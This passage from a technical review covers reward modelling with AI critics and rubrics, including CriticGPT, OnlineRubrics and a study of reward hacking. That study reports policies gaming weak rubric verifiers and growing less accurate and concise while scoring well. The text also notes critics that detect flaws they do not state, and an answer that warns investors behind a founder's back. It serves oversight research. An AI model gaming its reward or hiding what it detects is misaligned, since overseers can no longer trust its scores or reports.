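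Pairs built from a correct description can also reward a different failure. In the case of the hidden $35,000 payment, a developer might build pairs that penalise helping the founder conceal it. If a language model writes the preferred answers, some of them might refuse but also warn the investors. Those pairs would teach the reward model to favour the leak, which Lynch and colleagues also count as a failure. To avoid this, the developer could add a third answer that refuses and explains the refusal only to the founder, and mark it as preferred over each of the other two.

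## Open-ended critiques and rubrics

Somebody has to describe a failure before developers can correct it, and language models can write these descriptions. A model used this way, called a critic, reads a question and an answer and describes what is wrong with the answer. Targeted pairs are usually built around an attribute chosen in advance, but a critic names the fault after reading the answer, so nobody has to list possible faults beforehand.

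### From a critique to a preference pair

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give an example in which the task is to summarise the setting of a story about a king named Steve. The answer places the story in a medieval kingdom and describes the king and the narrator. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The revised answer adds "in the video game Minecraft" and changes almost nothing else.

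The revision and the original can serve as a preference pair, with the revision preferred. Saunders and colleagues trained models to write such revisions but did not train a reward model on the pairs. Such a pair is targeted because the critique names the attribute in which the two answers differ. The critique names it after the original answer is written but before the pair exists, as the first claim requires.

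Whatever the critic overlooks stays in both versions and cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. Here both versions describe the characters, which the question didn't ask about, so the pair doesn't discourage irrelevant material, though it does slightly reward length. Most of the model-written critiques in this study were about omissions from a summary, and pairs built from such critiques would mostly train a reward model to favour answers that include more.

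### Faults a model recognises but doesn't state

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI mainly studied whether critiques help people judge answers. They asked people to find faults in summaries, either alone or with eight model-written critiques. People with critiques found about 50% more faults. In some summaries, the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw and recorded it. People found this flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with critiques, so the person and the critic together still missed more than half of these flaws.

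The team also trained its models to judge whether an answer contained any flaw, without saying which. They could then compare the flaws a model can detect with the flaws it can describe. The model wrote two answers to a question, and the researchers picked one twice, once by the model's yes-or-no judgement and once by how serious people found the flaws in its critiques. On summaries and logic puzzles, the yes-or-no judgement picked better answers, so the models were responding to something their critiques left out. On addition and reading comprehension, the critiques did better. The gap on summaries stayed about the same as models got larger.

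The unstated part may be a spurious attribute rather than a real fault. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a particular writer's style and guess that this writer's summaries tend to be flawed. A yes-or-no judgement would not reveal this. But critiques won't help if the unstated part is a real fault. The researchers acknowledge that their approach does not deal with cases "where a model cannot put into words what the problem is".

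### CriticGPT

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

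OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs and in more than 80% on inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. But it reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people did, at a rate McAleese and colleagues call "still quite high". Critiques containing more claims identified more real bugs but also included more false ones. People working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people alone and invented fewer problems than the model alone.

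Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them but less often added new ones. This is only weak evidence that CriticGPT had found everything important, because the same group of contractors missed many of the inserted bugs when they worked alone. In a separate test on difficult competition problems, critiques did not significantly help people tell a working program from a faulty one.

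CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of them not about code. When it reported a problem, a person checked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of cases the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates CriticGPT's advantage somewhat, because the 24% appears to cover only answers it had criticised, and a confident critique may influence the person reading it.

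The inserted bugs affected CriticGPT much as a list of bugs to look for would have, though nobody gave it one. McAleese and colleagues found that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT. To compensate, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose one by its reward plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. This made the critiques more thorough, but the method could select only from complaints the model produced.

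### Reward models that write their own criteria

A reward model can also write a critique as part of its own judgement. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), a paper on work at the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model trained to read the question and the answers, write principles for judging the answers, and then criticise them by those principles. Crome uses such lists only to build training data, whereas DeepSeek's model writes new principles whenever it scores an answer. It can therefore respond to a kind of answer that appears only after policy training begins.

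Other critics follow principles that people wrote in advance. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (2025) contrasts models that propose their own principles with an earlier approach in which a model criticises its answers against a fixed constitution. The constitution influences which faults the model looks for, although the model words the criticism itself.

Developers usually train critique-writing reward models by checking whether the final verdict matches the preference label. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that a model choosing between only two answers can easily reach the right verdict after a bad critique, and training then reinforces the critique too. For example, a critique might praise an answer's accuracy when the model chose it for its length, which would hide a length bias.

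Their remedy uses 12,000 human critiques to train a second model that lists the points a good critique of a given pair should cover. If a critique gets m of these points right, misses u and misstates e, it scores

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

and the reward model earns this score as a bonus when its verdict is correct. The second model also writes such lists for 48,000 pairs that have labels but no human critiques.

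To measure the effect, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare the critiques behind correct verdicts with human ones. A critique counted as unreliable if it agreed with the human critique on at most half of its core arguments. Unreliable critiques accompanied 25.8% of correct verdicts without the bonus and 17.1% with it. Overall agreement remained low, rising from 15.0 to 19.4 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Human critiques are incomplete too, so some of this disagreement may come from valid points they omit.

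### Rubrics that grow during training

A rubric is a written list of criteria for one question, each with a weight. A language model, called the verifier, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's reward is the total weight of those criteria divided by the maximum possible. Rubrics can replace a trained reward model. They make the problem of unnamed attributes easy to see, because an attribute that isn't on the list earns nothing.

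Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that says this and adds an irrelevant fact about acids gets full marks. So does one that instead adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, because the rubric's author anticipated neither addition.

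OnlineRubrics adds criteria during training. At each step, it compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini reads each pair, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. Removing duplicates leaves about eight new criteria for each question.

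To test it, Rezaei and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, in several ways. The table gives results in percent. The first three columns come from training on general questions, and the last comes from separate training on science questions. In the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks, a judge model compares answers. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Rubric used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard | GPQA |
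|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written, fixed | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Human-written plus general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Human-written plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Growing, compared with starting model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| Growing, compared with previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

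The growing rubrics did best in every column. But the fixed human rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points without improving the length-adjusted rate, which suggests the policy mostly learned to write longer answers. On the length-adjusted measure, growing rubrics gained 2.4 to 3.5 points over the fixed ones, and adding the same general requirements to every question gained 2.3.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of updating the rubric. No comparison run extracted eight extra criteria for each question by comparing pairs of answers from the starting model and then kept the rubric fixed. Some of the gain may therefore come from having more criteria, or from finding them by comparing pairs, rather than from updating them.

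Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a short proof. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, then

error in the training gradient ≤ S × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where S measures how strongly the policy's output probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. If the rubric lacks two criteria with weights of 5 and 3, adding the first lowers the total from 8 to 3. However, nobody can calculate how much weight is still missing without knowing the missing criteria. The proof also assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs to the true reward. If o3-mini adds a spurious criterion with a weight of 4, the same calculation adds 4 to the total.

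The instructions to o3-mini require every new criterion to come from one of the two answers and not from o3-mini's own knowledge. A fault that both answers share therefore produces no difference to report, much as WIMHF can't detect an attribute that never varies within a pair. The instructions also call for criteria that separate helpful answers from "those gaming the system". One resulting criterion, that an answer should avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", is a useful addition, but the prompt had suggested the general idea.

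Some faults would be hard to anticipate without watching the policy. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a small experiment that trained a policy repeatedly on one request for a survey of research on retrieval-augmented generation. The initial rubric asked only that the answer mention the first paper on the technique. During training, the policy produced an answer with unwanted reasoning in computer code, which few people would think to forbid in a rubric for a literature survey.

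Later methods differ mainly in where the new criteria come from. In *EvoRubric* (2026), the policy learns to write criteria as well as answers, and a memory carries selected criteria from one round to the next. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises existing criteria in response to the policy's errors while keeping what the original rubric was meant to require.

### How policies exploit missing criteria

A policy can earn undeserved reward from a rubric in two ways. The verifier can credit it for criteria it hasn't met, or it can meet the criteria while its answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured both.

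They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on medical and science questions, with a separate rubric for each question. To detect undeserved credit, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the verifier that three frontier models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, that share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

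The stronger verifier did not solve the second problem. The panel compared medical answers from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with answers from the starting model. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

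The content of the rubrics is a likely explanation. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, while 8.6% depended on being correct or avoiding something. Suppose a rubric has nine criteria of the first kind and one of the second, all with equal weight. An answer that adds three required facts and makes the one error the rubric forbids gains 30 points out of 100 and loses 10. If the rubric doesn't mention the error, the answer loses nothing. There are many more ways to be wrong than a rubric can list, so the attributes these rubrics leave unnamed are mostly faults.

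Scoring the answers with another rubric might not reveal the decline. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy with the stronger verifier kept improving until the end of training. About 76% of HealthBench's weight also goes to criteria that reward the presence of content.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once, and their analysis of the criteria is correlational. The judges without a rubric were also language models, which may have biases. But the same models reversed their preference without the rubric, so a general dislike of the trained policy's style can't explain the result. The large fall in conciseness also fits Russell's warning about variables that an objective leaves out.

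*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some of the criteria at each training step to make exploitation harder. This stops the policy from training on the same rubric every time, but it cannot supply a criterion that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before training, arguing that methods like dropout leave its defects in place. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding penalties for specific faults or updating the rubrics during training. A criterion against over-enumeration, like the one OnlineRubrics added, would address part of the decline they measured.

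### How varied are critics' criteria?

Language models seem to be better at applying criteria than at thinking of them. In *RubricBench* (2026), the judge model DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 38.8% accuracy without a rubric and 57.8% when it wrote its own. Across the judges tested, human-written rubrics added about another 26 points, and the gap was no smaller for frontier models. *RubricRAG* (2026) found a similar weakness on medical questions, where generated rubrics captured some of the general intent of human ones but missed detailed clinical criteria. The drug interaction warning in the earlier example could be one such criterion.

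Human rubrics are not always the better standard, though. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) had three language models check whether criteria for judging moral reasoning were broadly applicable. About 60% of the human criteria passed, compared with about 81% of the AI criteria. This test does not measure coverage, since a criterion that applies to only one case may fail it and still describe the most important fault in that case.

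Training can also narrow what a critic reports. One of the rewards in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) averages six fixed scores for whether a critique is specific, actionable, important, faithful, comprehensive and constructive. The scores don't specify which faults to look for, but they could discourage a critic from reporting a vague suspicion that it can't yet turn into advice.

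The most direct evidence on variety comes from critiques of photographs. For *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,227 photographs from an online forum, each with three critiques by people, and had nine models critique the same photographs. People tended to raise only a few points, which differed from person to person. The models covered nearly every aspect of a photograph each time and repeated themselves across critiques of the same photograph, even when instructed to write at human length.

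Judge models and two human annotators rated how similar the models' critiques were in substance to the human ones. Each model averaged between 1.81 and 2.59 on a five-point scale, close to "mostly different". These ratings do not show that the models missed important faults, since people also disagree about photographs. Judges even preferred the frontier models' critiques to the human ones.

A further test suggests that the models relied on stock criteria. When Ghiasvand and colleagues withheld the photograph and supplied only the text of the post, the models' critiques scored almost the same on automatic measures of similarity to the human critiques. Critiquing photographs is far from a chat model's usual work, so models may behave differently when they critique written answers. But if they also repeat themselves there, asking one model for more critiques will produce many preference pairs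 about the same few faults.
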